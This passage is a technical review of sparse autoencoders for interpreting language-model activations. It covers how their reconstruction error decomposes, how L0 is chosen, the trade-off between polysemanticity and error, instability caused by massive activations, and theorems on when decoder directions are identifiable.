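The drop from the current total to the constant is the estimate for missing concepts. The gap between the constant and the horizontal line is linear error that persists at any width. For example, suppose an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, the curve levels off at 22%, and a linear map predicts half of the error. Then 8 points belong to missing concepts, 7 to persistent linear error and 15 to nonlinear error. (These numbers are invented.)

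For an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the linear and nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error were about equal in size. Across the SAEs studied, a linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, with lower values for wider SAEs and higher L0. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. Wider SAEs tended to reconstruct the same tokens poorly as narrower ones did. On individual tokens, the linear error shrank with width while the nonlinear error hardly changed.

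The estimate for missing concepts is the least certain, because it depends on extending a curve beyond the widths of existing SAEs. The horizontal line for nonlinear error is also specific to the middle layers. In the other layers Engels and colleagues examined, this error seemed to fall somewhat as the SAEs got wider, though they had few SAEs to check this with.

### What each part could mean

If the linear error consisted largely of concepts the original SAE had not learned, a second SAE should be able to learn them. Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear error of the layer 20 SAE and another on its nonlinear error. The SAE trained on linear error left about 54% of the variance in that error unexplained, compared with about 59% for the SAE trained on nonlinear error. Automated descriptions of latents were also about 5 percentage points more accurate for the SAE trained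 on linear error.

Both differences are consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer unlearned concepts, but they are small. The linear part may not consist only of missing concepts either, because an SAE fails to reconstruct 54% of it.

Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part of the error consists mostly of mistakes on concepts that already have latents. When they kept the decoder fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower search for a good code, using the same number of active latents, the total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part stayed almost the same. Ordinary encoder mistakes therefore seem to explain little of it. The limit on active latents might explain more, since even a perfect encoder must leave out some concepts if it can use too few latents.

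A test of the method used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations with known directions, with some of the latents hidden and noise added. The estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with noise added to the input, and the nonlinear error correlated at 0.90 with noise added to the output. The method worked less well on sums of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Even without noise, the share explained by the reconstruction and the linear prediction together changed with the number of missing directions, although it should have stayed constant.

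That failure may come from cross-talk. When concepts are in superposition, a linear map usually cannot recover a missing concept's strength exactly, so some of the error from missing concepts will count as nonlinear.

The linearly predictable part of the error is ambiguous too. Engels and colleagues assume that a linear map can predict none of the mistakes on learned concepts. But if a latent has the right strength and the wrong direction, its error is $s_i(w_i - u_i)$, which is proportional to the concept's strength, so a linear map that recovers the strength can also predict the error. Uniform shrinkage is another mistake that a linear map can predict. They checked for it and found that the reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. If shrinkage explained the linear error, that error would point almost exactly along the activation, but its cosine with the activation was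 only about 0.5.

| Problem | Where its error mainly appears |
|---|---|
| A concept has no latent | linear part, if a linear map can read the concept |
| A latent has the right strength but the wrong direction | linear part |
| The encoder misses weak or crowded-out concepts | nonlinear part |
| A latent's direction includes another concept that always accompanies its own | possibly nowhere |

The case in the last row causes the most difficulty for using decoder directions. In the earlier pets example, the "dog" latent had a wrong direction but caused no reconstruction error, so no way of splitting that error could reveal the mistake.

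### Training on a narrower range of text

Even very large SAEs can miss concepts. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, note that the language model Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, while an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them. They propose training SAEs on one subject rather than on all kinds of text, so that more latents can represent that subject's concepts.

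One study trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma-2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance than the matching SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on general text. A linear map could also predict less of their error, as one would expect if they had learned concepts that the general SAEs missed. Their latents included one for infectious mononucleosis and one for taste sensations. The examples from Gemma Scope included latents for the word "often" and for forms of "get".

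Part of the gain is unsurprising, since specialising an SAE in a subject helps it on that subject. The nonlinear result is harder to interpret because O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, but also report nonlinear error as a larger fraction of activation variance. On that definition, the medical SAEs would have removed a lot of linear error but produced somewhat more nonlinear error, rather than leaving the same nonlinear error as before.

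### Replacing activations with reconstructions

Squared error weights every direction equally, but some directions may affect the model's output more than others. Suppose a concept has strength 0.1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.0025. If the activations have a total variance of 4, an SAE can drop this concept and lose only 0.06% of the variance, however important the concept is to the model's answers. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly points out that squared error doesn't directly measure whether one can still predict a property from the reconstruction.

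A more direct test replaces the activation with the reconstruction while the model runs. Researchers then measure the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. They often report the share of loss recovered:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}(x)$ is the loss of the unchanged model, $\mathrm{CE}(\hat{x})$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $\mathrm{CE}(0)$ is the loss when zeros replace it.

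This share can make an SAE look better than it is, because replacing a whole layer with zeros may greatly increase the loss. If the loss is 2.3 for the original model, 2.5 with the SAE and 10.3 with the layer zeroed, the SAE recovers 97.5%. But for a large language model, an increase of 0.2 can be equivalent to losing a great deal of training. When Gao and colleagues inserted their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

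More recent SAEs also noticeably increase the model's loss. *ReSAE* (2026) tests a method for replacing several layers at once. When reconstructions replaced the activations in four layers of Pythia-1.4B, with 320 active latents and each reconstruction computed from the clean activation, the loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398. This means the probability of the correct next token typically fell by about 13%.

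The same experiment shows that higher activation error can accompany lower loss. The ReSAEs explained less variance than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level, but gave a lower loss in this setting. When later layers instead received activations changed by earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs were better with very few active latents, and ReSAEs were better with 160 and 320.

Engels and colleagues used replacement to test the two parts of the error, adding either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and measuring how much of the lost performance returned. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more benefit from the linear part, so losing the nonlinear error also hurts performance. A low loss still doesn't establish that the decoder directions are right, because the model receives only their weighted sum, and different directions can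 give the same sum.

### A wrong direction with a smaller error

Wrong directions can give a better reconstruction than the right ones. In one example, two perpendicular concepts each have strength 1 when present. Concept 1 occurs alone on 70% of inputs, concept 2 occurs alone on 10%, and both occur on 20%. The SAE has two latents, only one of which may be active on any input, and no fixed vector $b$.

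| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error with $w_1$ and $w_2$ | Squared error with $w_1$ and $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 alone | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Both concepts | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Concept 2 alone | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The correct dictionary has to drop one concept whenever both occur. The dictionary with the mixed direction reconstructs those inputs exactly but does worse on the rarer inputs with concept 2 alone. Its mean squared error is a quarter of the correct dictionary's, even though its second direction is 45° away from concept 2.

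The best second direction is slightly less extreme. If we tilt it away from $w_2$ towards $w_1$ by an angle $\varphi$, the mean squared error is

$$0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\varphi) + 0.1 \sin^2\varphi$$

This is lowest at $\varphi \approx 38°$, where it is about 0.044. In general, if both concepts occur together on a share $q$ of inputs and concept 2 occurs alone on a share $r$, the best angle satisfies $\tan 2\varphi = 2q/r$. This angle is zero only if the concepts never occur together. Even with $q = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, it is about 6°.

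### Choosing L0

The problem in this example arises because the inputs contain 1.2 concepts on average, but the SAE is limited to one active latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that many SAEs for language models have the same problem, because researchers treat L0 as a free choice when it has a correct value.

They began with artificial data containing five perpendicular concepts, with an average of two present at a time. An SAE with L0 = 2 learned all five directions. When they started an SAE at this correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from the solution. The latents for four of the concepts picked up a component of the fifth concept's direction, which was positive when the fifth tended to occur with the other four and negative when it tended to occur without them.

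A larger test used 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average, and an SAE with 50 latents. At L0 = 11, the SAE recovered every direction. At L0 = 5, mixing affected every latent, yet this incorrect dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct dictionary. Anyone choosing between SAEs by their reconstruction at a fixed low L0 would therefore have rejected the correct one.

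Too high an L0 also caused mixing, although many latents stayed correct at L0 = 18. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a construction that shows how extra active latents can do harm. Suppose the only concept has direction $v$, but two latents may be active, and let $u$ be any direction perpendicular to $v$. The latents $0.5v + 0.87u$ and $0.5v - 0.87u$, each with activity 1, add up to $v$. The reconstruction error is zero, but both latents point 60° away from the concept, and similar pairs exist at any angle below 90°. Switching off one latent leaves a large component along $u$ that was not in the original activation.

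Nobody knows the correct L0 for real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate it from the decoder. Their method subtracts $b$ from each activation in a batch of $B$ and computes its inner product with every decoder direction. The decoder-projection score $s_n$ is the $nB$-th largest of these inner products, where $n$ is well above any plausible L0. If each direction represents one concept, most directions should have an inner product near zero with a typical activation, so the score should be low. Directions that mix concepts raise the score because they also have a component along other concepts present in the activation.

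In the two-concept example, ten typical inputs and two latents give 20 inner products. With the correct dictionary, 12 of them are 1 and 8 are 0. With the mixed dictionary, 19 are positive, and the number in position 13 rises from 0 to 0.71.

In the artificial data with 50 concepts, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B at many values of L0. At layer 12, the score for BatchTopK SAEs was lowest at an L0 of about 200–250. Simple classifiers that used only a few latents to recognise labelled properties of text, tested on more than 100 tasks, also performed best around these values. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

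The agreement between the score and the classifiers is good evidence that an L0 far below 200 is harmful at that layer, but the evidence for an exact value is weaker. At layer 5 the score had no clear minimum near the best classifiers, only a bend before it rose sharply at low L0, and locating a bend takes judgement. The classifiers also test whether latents detect a property, which a latent can do even if its decoder direction is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves describe the score as an imperfect guide.

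Their result may also partly explain the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues measured at an L0 of about 60 on a different, larger model. If the correct L0 for that model is also in the hundreds, the limit on active latents could cause some of the error that persists at every width. Engels and colleagues did find that nonlinear error fell as L0 rose.

### The cost of monosemantic latents

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, turn the conflict into a general theory. The rate $R$ is L0, and the distortion $D$ is the mean squared activation error. Polysemanticity is

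$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \max_i \cos^2(u_k, w_i)\Big)$$

which is 0 if every latent's direction matches some concept's direction, up to sign. It concerns directions, so a latent can fire for one concept only and still count as polysemantic. In the two-concept example, $P$ is 0 for the correct dictionary and 0.25 for the mixed one.

They then ask for the smallest rate that an SAE can achieve within given limits on distortion and polysemanticity. Their first theorem is that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower this rate, or the smallest distortion at a fixed rate, because every SAE that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one. The theorem holds for any data, but it leaves open whether requiring monosemantic latents raises the rate or distortion at all.

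To show when there is a real cost, Mencattini and colleagues assume that the concept directions are perpendicular, that each concept is either absent or present at strength 1, and that each latent writes a plain sum of one or more concepts. For an SAE whose latents each write one concept, and which never writes an absent one, they prove that

$$D + R = \text{average number of concepts present}$$

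Each additional active latent removes exactly one unit of squared error. The correct dictionary in the two-concept example has $D + R = 0.2 + 1 = 1.2$. To match the mixed dictionary's error of 0.05, a monosemantic SAE would need at least 1.15 active latents on average, while the mixed one needs only 1. Whenever the best SAE at some rate is polysemantic, a monosemantic SAE with an equal or smaller error must have a higher rate.

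They also work out when mixing pays. Suppose there are three concepts $i$, $j$ and $k$, two latents, and one active latent per input. Compare separate latents for $j$ and $k$ with a joint latent for $i$ and $j$ plus a latent for $k$. The joint latent gives a smaller error exactly when

$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j$$

where each $p$ is the probability that exactly those concepts are present. What matters is how often concepts occur together, which is different from correlation. The two-concept example makes the difference plain. Concept 1 is present on 90% of inputs and concept 2 on 30%, so independent concepts would occur together on 27%. They actually do so on 20%, which is a negative correlation, and yet the best direction for the second latent contains a positive amount of concept 1.

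This seems to conflict with the negative components that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for negatively correlated concepts. One possible reason is that their SAEs could learn the fixed vector $b$, which can absorb the average activation and leave the deviations from it, whereas Mencattini and colleagues set $b$ to zero.

Assuming that concepts are perpendicular is a serious restriction, because it rules out superposition. Mencattini and colleagues also ran an experiment with 20 concepts in six dimensions, and still found that lower polysemanticity came with a higher rate or a larger error. The trade-off between polysemanticity, rate and error therefore doesn't depend on perpendicular directions, though the exact formula does.

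They also used the theory to judge nine existing measures of SAE quality on Gemma SAEs. They argue that a valid measure of polysemanticity should improve as the limits on rate and error loosen, but none clearly did. For TopK SAEs, scores based on automated descriptions worsened in 89% of comparisons, and scores from classifiers that use a few latents worsened in 35%. This is weaker evidence against the measures than it looks, because the theorem concerns the least polysemantic SAE possible within each limit, and training may not find it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that trained SAEs can get worse when L0 is too high, so even a perfect measure could fail this test.

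### How much a better L0 or objective can fix

A suitable limit on the number of active latents removes some of the conflict. If two latents may be active in the two-concept example, the correct dictionary has no error, while the mixed dictionary still has an error of 0.05 with non-negative codes, so minimising error favours the correct directions. Similarly, the SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on artificial data became correct at the true L0. This fits the earlier finding by Peng and colleagues that narrow SAEs recovered general concepts better when they could use more active latents.

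Training methods can help find such a limit. JumpReLU SAEs settled near the true L0 of 11 for a wide range of sparsity penalties. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the correct directions, but one that started at 2 kept many wrong ones. An automatic search for the L0 with the lowest decoder-projection score worked on the artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

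A single value of L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some and too low for others. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which might explain why it did better than BatchTopK at high L0.

An SAE with too few latents can also mix concepts when there is no effective limit on L0. In the example from Mencattini and colleagues with three concepts and two latents, suppose that both latents can be active at once, that $i$ and $j$ occur together on 20% of inputs, and that each occurs without the other on 10%. If one latent represents $j$ and the other $k$, the SAE misses $i$ on 30% of inputs. If one latent represents $k$ and the other writes both $i$ and $j$ only when both are present, the SAE misses one concept on only 20%. The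 remedy is to add latents, since raising L0 makes no difference.

Neither remedy resolves the case of "dog" and "pet", where several sets of directions give zero error. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that lowering polysemanticity without raising the rate or the error requires different training data. Narrower data may not help, though. "Fever" and "infection" probably occur together more often in medical text than in general text, so training an SAE only on medical text might favor mixing them more strongly, even as its activation error falls.

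## When small reconstruction error fixes the directions

Even zero activation error does not determine an SAE's decoder directions. In the earlier example with a single concept direction $v$, two latents had decoder directions 60° from $v$ on opposite sides. They reconstructed every activation exactly because their components perpendicular to $v$ cancelled, although each direction had a cosine of only 0.5 with $v$.

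### One direction, many exact solutions

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves a more general version. Let the activation be $av$, where the strength $a$ can be positive or negative. Let $q$ be any direction perpendicular to $v$, and choose any angle $\theta$ between 0° and 90°. Four latents are enough:

$$u_1 = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, q, \quad u_2 = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, q, \quad u_3 = -u_1, \quad u_4 = -u_2$$

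If $a$ is positive, latents 1 and 2 each have activity $a/(2\cos\theta)$, and their contributions sum to exactly $av$. If $a$ is negative, latents 3 and 4 reconstruct $av$ in the same way. A TopK SAE that allows at least two active latents can implement this for every $\theta$ and every $q$, so there are infinitely many solutions with no error. The decoder directions of two such solutions can be nearly perpendicular. If one SAE uses $q$ and another uses a direction perpendicular to both $q$ and $v$, any decoder direction in the first has an absolute cosine of $\cos^2\theta$ with any in the second, which is 0.03 at $\theta = 80°$.

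Ablation can be misleading here. Removing one latent of an active pair leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, while removing both leaves $a^2$. At 80°, removing one leaves more than eight times as much error as removing both, because nothing cancels the remaining latent's component perpendicular to the data direction. Ranking latents by the error their removal causes would put the removed latent near the top, although it points 80° away from the only direction in the data.

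### Massive activations in language models

Language models produce data much like this. In many of them, early layers write a few extremely large values, called massive activations, at certain tokens, which then attract attention from later layers. The study trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, where the first principal component (the direction along which activations vary most) accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

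In each model, between 38 and 106 latents, about 1% of those in use, were moderately aligned with this direction and together reconstructed it. At most 2.6% of them had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in an SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with about 47% to 66% of latents across whole dictionaries. Of the 50 GPT-2 latents whose removal raised the model's loss the most, 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected among 50 latents picked at random.

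If these latents matter mainly because their sideways parts cancel, removing only those parts should have most of the effect of removing the latents entirely. In four models, it had 88% to 100% of that effect, even though the dominant direction was still reconstructed as well as before. In the two Gemma models, where the first component accounted for 70% and 78% of the variance, the most influential latents were more reproducible than average.

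A dominant direction also makes the reconstruction error look small. If it holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the overall unexplained share is about $1 - w$ times the unexplained share in the other directions. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

Adding a penalty on the size of the code made the top latents far more reproducible. On GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. With decoder directions of length 1 and a non-negative code, the entries of the code must sum to at least the length of the activation they reconstruct, and they reach this minimum only if every active latent points along the activation. The tilted pair needs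 a total of $|a|/\cos\theta$, which is twice the minimum when $\theta$ is 60°.

However, the penalty favours latents that point along the activation, and the activation points in a concept's direction only when that concept occurs alone. In the pets example, the penalty favoured a latent halfway between the dog and pet directions. The high match rates therefore show that the penalty selects one solution, but that solution may not be correct.

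The study's other remedy removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back to the reconstruction. In the models with unstable top latents, this raised the match rate of the top 50 latents to between 73% and 99.5%. The match rate across whole dictionaries was still only 44% to 68%, so massive activations explain the instability of the most influential latents but not most of the instability in the others.

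### Conditions that force two SAEs to agree

Nelson and colleagues prove that small error does fix the directions under further conditions. Their theorem compares two SAEs with the same number of latents, the same number $k$ of active latents on each input, and decoder directions of length 1. It requires the activations to have bounded length and both SAEs to satisfy four conditions:

- **Isometry.** The latents active on any two inputs, taken together, satisfy the restricted isometry property at some level $\delta$ below 1.
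- **Crossing.** For every latent, there are two inputs whose sets of active latents have only that latent in common.
- **Variation.** Among the inputs that activate a given set of $k$ latents, the strengths vary independently enough to fill a region with positive $k$-dimensional volume.
- **Error on every input.** On almost every input, the length of the activation error is at most $\varepsilon$, which must itself be below an explicit limit.

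The theorem then gives a one-to-one matching between the latents of the two SAEs. Up to sign, the distance between matched decoder directions $u_i$ and $u'_i$ is at most

$$\frac{4\sqrt{k}}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}$$

Here $\zeta$ measures the variation in the strengths and would be zero if the codes for some set of latents had fewer than $k$ dimensions. A similar bound applies to the codes. If $\varepsilon$ goes to zero and everything else stays fixed, both disagreements go to zero.

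The proof is easiest to picture with $k = 2$. Inputs that activate latents 1 and 2 lie close to one plane, and inputs that activate latents 1 and 3 lie close to another. The two planes intersect in a line along the direction of latent 1. A second SAE with small error has to cover the same planes with pairs of its own latents, and the direction of the latent shared by these pairs must be close to the same line.

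Each condition rules out one way this argument could fail. Without variation, the inputs on the first plane might all lie along a single line, and the second SAE could then use a different plane through that line. Without isometry, the two planes might almost coincide, and a tiny error could then greatly shift the line where they meet. Without crossing, latents 1 and 2 might always fire together, and no pair of planes would separate them.

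The tilted pair at the start of this section violates the crossing condition because its latents always fire together, and the variation condition because they always fire with equal strength. It satisfies the isometry condition for positive strengths, with $\delta$ = 0.5, because the cosine between its directions is −0.5.

Crossing also fails when one concept implies another. If an SAE has correct latents for "dog" and "pet", any two inputs that activate "dog" also both activate "pet". This fits Peng and colleagues' result, which guarantees when such a latent fires but not its direction. Otherwise, crossing is a fairly mild condition, because it requires only some inputs that separate the latents, whereas Peng and colleagues' theorem on efficient dictionaries requires every combination of $K$ concepts to occur.

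While formalising the proof in Lean, software that checks mathematical arguments, Nelson and colleagues found that their original variation condition was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. The machine-checked theorem assumes a suitably varied set of inputs, and a separate written proof uses the new condition to show that such a set exists.

### Average error and error on every input

SAE training minimises the average error, which can be small even if the error on some inputs is large. Suppose a concept occurs alone on 0.1% of inputs, always at strength 1, and the SAE reconstructs all other inputs perfectly. If the concept's latent is 45° off, the squared error is 0.5 on inputs with the concept but only 0.0005 on average. If a second SAE's latent is 45° off in the opposite direction, the two latents are perpendicular even though both SAEs have a small average error. The theorem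 excludes this case because the error has length 0.71 on every input with the concept.

The required error is also far below what real SAEs achieve. Even if all the relevant groups of latents are perpendicular, so that $\delta = 0$, the formula requires

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\zeta}{24\sqrt{k}}$$

In this case $\zeta$ cannot exceed the length of a reconstruction, which is about 1 for activations of length 1. With $k = 40$, the length of the error on every input must therefore be below about 0.007. Nelson and colleagues scaled their activations to length 1, and their most accurate SAE on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.148, or a typical error length of 0.38. This is more than 50 times the limit.

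That comparison is generous because it uses the largest conceivable $\zeta$. With 4,096 latents and 40 active, the proof's value of $\zeta$ is below $10^{-3000}$. The theorem describes what happens as the error vanishes, but its bound is not useful for SAEs of this size.

### The same directions with different codes

Two autoencoders that agree on the directions can still disagree on the codes, unless the dictionary meets a condition such as isometry. Nelson and colleagues prove that for any $k \geq 2$ and any dictionary size with at least $k$ dimensions and $k + 2$ latents, there is a dictionary that does not determine the encoder. For any continuous encoder for this dictionary, there is another that meets the same limits on error and active latents. The two encoders activate different latents on some inputs, as long as the inputs use the ambiguous part of the dictionary.

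The construction places four decoder directions in one plane, as in the earlier example where the activation (3, 3) had two exact codes. A trained SAE is unlikely to look like the full construction, because all of the construction's directions lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace. With $k = 40$, an SAE built this way could not represent activations that vary in more than 40 dimensions. The theorem shows that stable directions do not guarantee unambiguous codes, but finding out how often real SAEs have ambiguous codes requires measurement.

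### Lower error and agreement in practice

Nelson and colleagues trained several SAEs of each type from different random seeds. For each pair of SAEs, they matched the latents one to one and measured the average absolute cosine between matched decoder directions. They used the earlier synthetic data, built from 4,096 random directions, and activations from two real models. Every SAE had 4,096 latents and $k = 40$.

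| SAE | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: cosine | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: cosine | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.217 | 0.836 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.235 | 0.862 |
| AbsTopK with regulariser | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.237 | 0.846 |
| AbsTopK with regulariser and multistep encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.191 | 0.807 |

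On the synthetic data, lower error went with closer agreement. Part of the improvement from TopK to AbsTopK came from the test's design, because about half the synthetic strengths were negative and a TopK code has no negative entries. The regulariser made almost no difference. The largest drop in error, from 0.318 to 0.001, came from replacing the encoder.

The usual encoder is nearly linear, since only its last step is nonlinear. Nelson and colleagues instead used a multistep encoder based on a 2010 design by Gregor and LeCun, who found that simple encoders could not compute good sparse codes even for a fixed dictionary. The new encoder starts from a code of zeros and repeats the following step five times:

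$$z^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{AbsTopK}\big(S z^{\text{old}} + E(x - b)\big)$$

$E$ is the usual encoder matrix, and $S$ is a further matrix that the SAE learns. To see why repetition helps, let $U$ be the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions, and set $E = U^\top$ and $S = I - U^\top U$. The expression in brackets then becomes

$$z^{\text{old}} + U^\top\big(x - b - U z^{\text{old}}\big)$$

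Each step corrects the code using the part of the activation that the current code does not reconstruct. In the earlier example, "cat" has strength 3, "happy" has strength 2, and their directions have a cosine of 0.6. With $b = 0$, the first step gives 4.2 and 3.8, both too high. The second overcorrects to 1.92 and 1.28, and the fifth gives 3.16 and 2.23. Tilted encoder vectors could get this example exactly right in one step, but the advantage of revising the code grows once there are more concepts than dimensions and no fixed tilt works for every combination.

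A comparison on the synthetic data supports this account. For AbsTopK SAEs, the agreement between the active latents of two runs was 0.487 with their own encoders and 0.914 when a slower standard algorithm computed the codes from the same dictionaries. The directions were therefore good enough for much more consistent codes, and the near-linear encoder limited the agreement. The multistep encoder raised the agreement to 0.997.

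The relation between error and agreement was different on real activations. For both Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2, the SAE with the multistep encoder had the lowest error but also the lowest cosine between runs. On Pythia-160M, replacing activations with its reconstructions also increased the language model's loss the least, so choosing by either measure would have selected the least reproducible type of SAE. AbsTopK had a larger error than plain TopK but more reproducible directions.

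Nelson and colleagues think optimisation is the main remaining obstacle. The multistep encoder was expressive enough to reduce the error, so they suspect that training runs reach different solutions for reasons unrelated to the architecture. They also mention that 4,096 latents may be too few.

Their explanation is plausible, but the results do not establish it. Real activations may have many decompositions with similar errors, and a more flexible encoder may make more of them available. In that case, better optimisation would lower the error without bringing the runs closer together. The synthetic experiment cannot rule this out, because its data are random combinations of exactly 4,096 directions, which gives training many inputs that separate them. Real concepts may outnumber the latents or imply one another. The theorem does not settle the question either, because the measured errors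 are far above its limit.

### Recovery when concepts are extremely sparse

The results so far concern agreement between SAEs. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines when an SAE recovers the concepts themselves. It studies a simple SAE that has no offsets and uses the same vectors to encode and decode. In the data, concepts occur independently, and each is absent with probability $S$.

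As $S$ approaches 1, almost every nonzero input contains a single concept. Cui and colleagues prove that the correct directions minimise the error in this limit if no two concept directions have a positive cosine. This is because a single concept produces its own strength at the right latent and zero or a negative number at all the others, and the ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. If the SAE also has exactly as many latents as concepts, the correct directions are the only solution apart from reordering.

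The condition on cosines limits the theorem to at most twice as many concepts as dimensions, because in $d$ dimensions at most $2d$ nonzero vectors can have no positive cosine between any two of them. Cui and colleagues' synthetic test exceeds this limit, with 200 concepts in 20 dimensions, where the theorem covers at most 40. A negative offset could remove small positive responses, but the SAE in the theorem has no such offset.

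When concepts are less sparse, the codes can be wrong even if the directions are right. In one of their examples, concept 1 has direction (1, 0), and concepts 2 and 3 have the opposite directions (0, 1) and (0, −1). With strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and an SAE with the correct directions produces the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). The reconstruction is exact, but in the code concept 2 drops from strongest to second strongest and concept 3 is missing. No encoder could avoid this, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation.

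Their second example uses three directions at 120° to each other, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE's code is (0.3, 0, 0), which leaves a quarter of the activation's squared length unexplained. A better encoder would help here, because the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) reconstructs the activation exactly and puts the two strongest concepts in the right order, although their strengths are still too low. The near-linear encoder does not produce this code because the concepts' contributions partly cancel one another in every inner product.

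Cui and colleagues also show that for opposite pairs and some other regular arrangements, the correct directions minimise the error at any sparsity. Other directions may do equally well, though, so training may not find the correct ones. In the first example, an SAE with four latents could use two perpendicular directions and their opposites, all 45° away from the nearest concept, and still have zero error.

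Cui and colleagues propose giving more weight in the training loss to activation entries that mix fewer concepts, so that the loss better reflects the concepts. Mixing can't be observed directly, so they use variance as a substitute. On synthetic data with less sparse concepts, the weighting reduced the error in the recovered strengths. On Pythia-160M, it raised a score based on automated descriptions of latents by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers, with layer 3 rising from 77.8% to 84.6%.

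Such scores are at most indirect evidence about directions. Reweighting cannot resolve the exact ambiguities above, because two solutions with zero error still have zero error under any weights.

### Recovery when concepts rarely occur together

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several concepts per input, provided that any two of them rarely occur together. They assume that the activations are exact sums of concept directions with non-negative strengths, and that four conditions hold:

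- Each input contains at most a fixed number of concepts, however large the total number $N$ is.
- Each concept has a substantial average strength on the inputs that contain it.
- The concept directions are nearly perpendicular.
- Among the inputs that contain one concept, the share that also contains any given other concept is far below $1/\sqrt{N}$.

Any other exact decomposition that also meets these conditions has approximately the same directions, except that it may split one concept among several latents. This result doesn't require knowing $N$ in advance. Roughly speaking, the average of all inputs with a given concept points almost along that concept's direction, because the concept contributes to every one of those inputs and each other concept contributes only rarely.

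The last condition is very strict for text. With 16,384 concepts, $1/\sqrt{N}$ is about 0.8%, so the pet concept could appear in far fewer than 1 in 100 texts about dogs. The condition also requires nearly all inputs to separate two latents, whereas Nelson and colleagues require only some to do so. In synthetic tests with 256 concepts in 48 dimensions, Chen and colleagues found that recovery dropped sharply as the largest co-occurrence share approached $1/\sqrt{N}$, here about 6%.

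They also prove that a particular training method finds the concepts, which is a stronger result than showing that they are identifiable. The method, Bias Adaptation, controls how often each latent fires by adjusting its offset. The version in the proof works as follows:

1. Training starts with a very large number of latents in random directions, so that for each concept at least one latent happens to start slightly closer to it than usual.
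2. A fixed negative offset keeps this latent inactive on most inputs, but it is more likely to fire when its concept is present.
3. Each update moves the latent towards the inputs on which it fires. These contain the concept more often than chance would suggest, so the latent turns towards it and becomes more selective.

After a fixed number of updates, every concept has a latent whose cosine with it is close to 1. The proof assumes random Gaussian concept directions, concepts with similar frequencies, and latents that learn independently. Because the latents learn independently, many can learn the same concept, so more latents are needed to cover every concept. If each input contains three equally strong concepts, the required number of latents grows at least as fast as $N^{2.5}$, where $N$ is the number of concepts. Ignoring constant factors, this is about a million latents for 256 concepts.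 In simulations where latents could respond to what other latents had already learned, far fewer were enough.

The theorem guarantees a latent for each concept, but the many spare latents may not correspond to any concept. A user who picks a latent therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether its direction is one of the correct ones.

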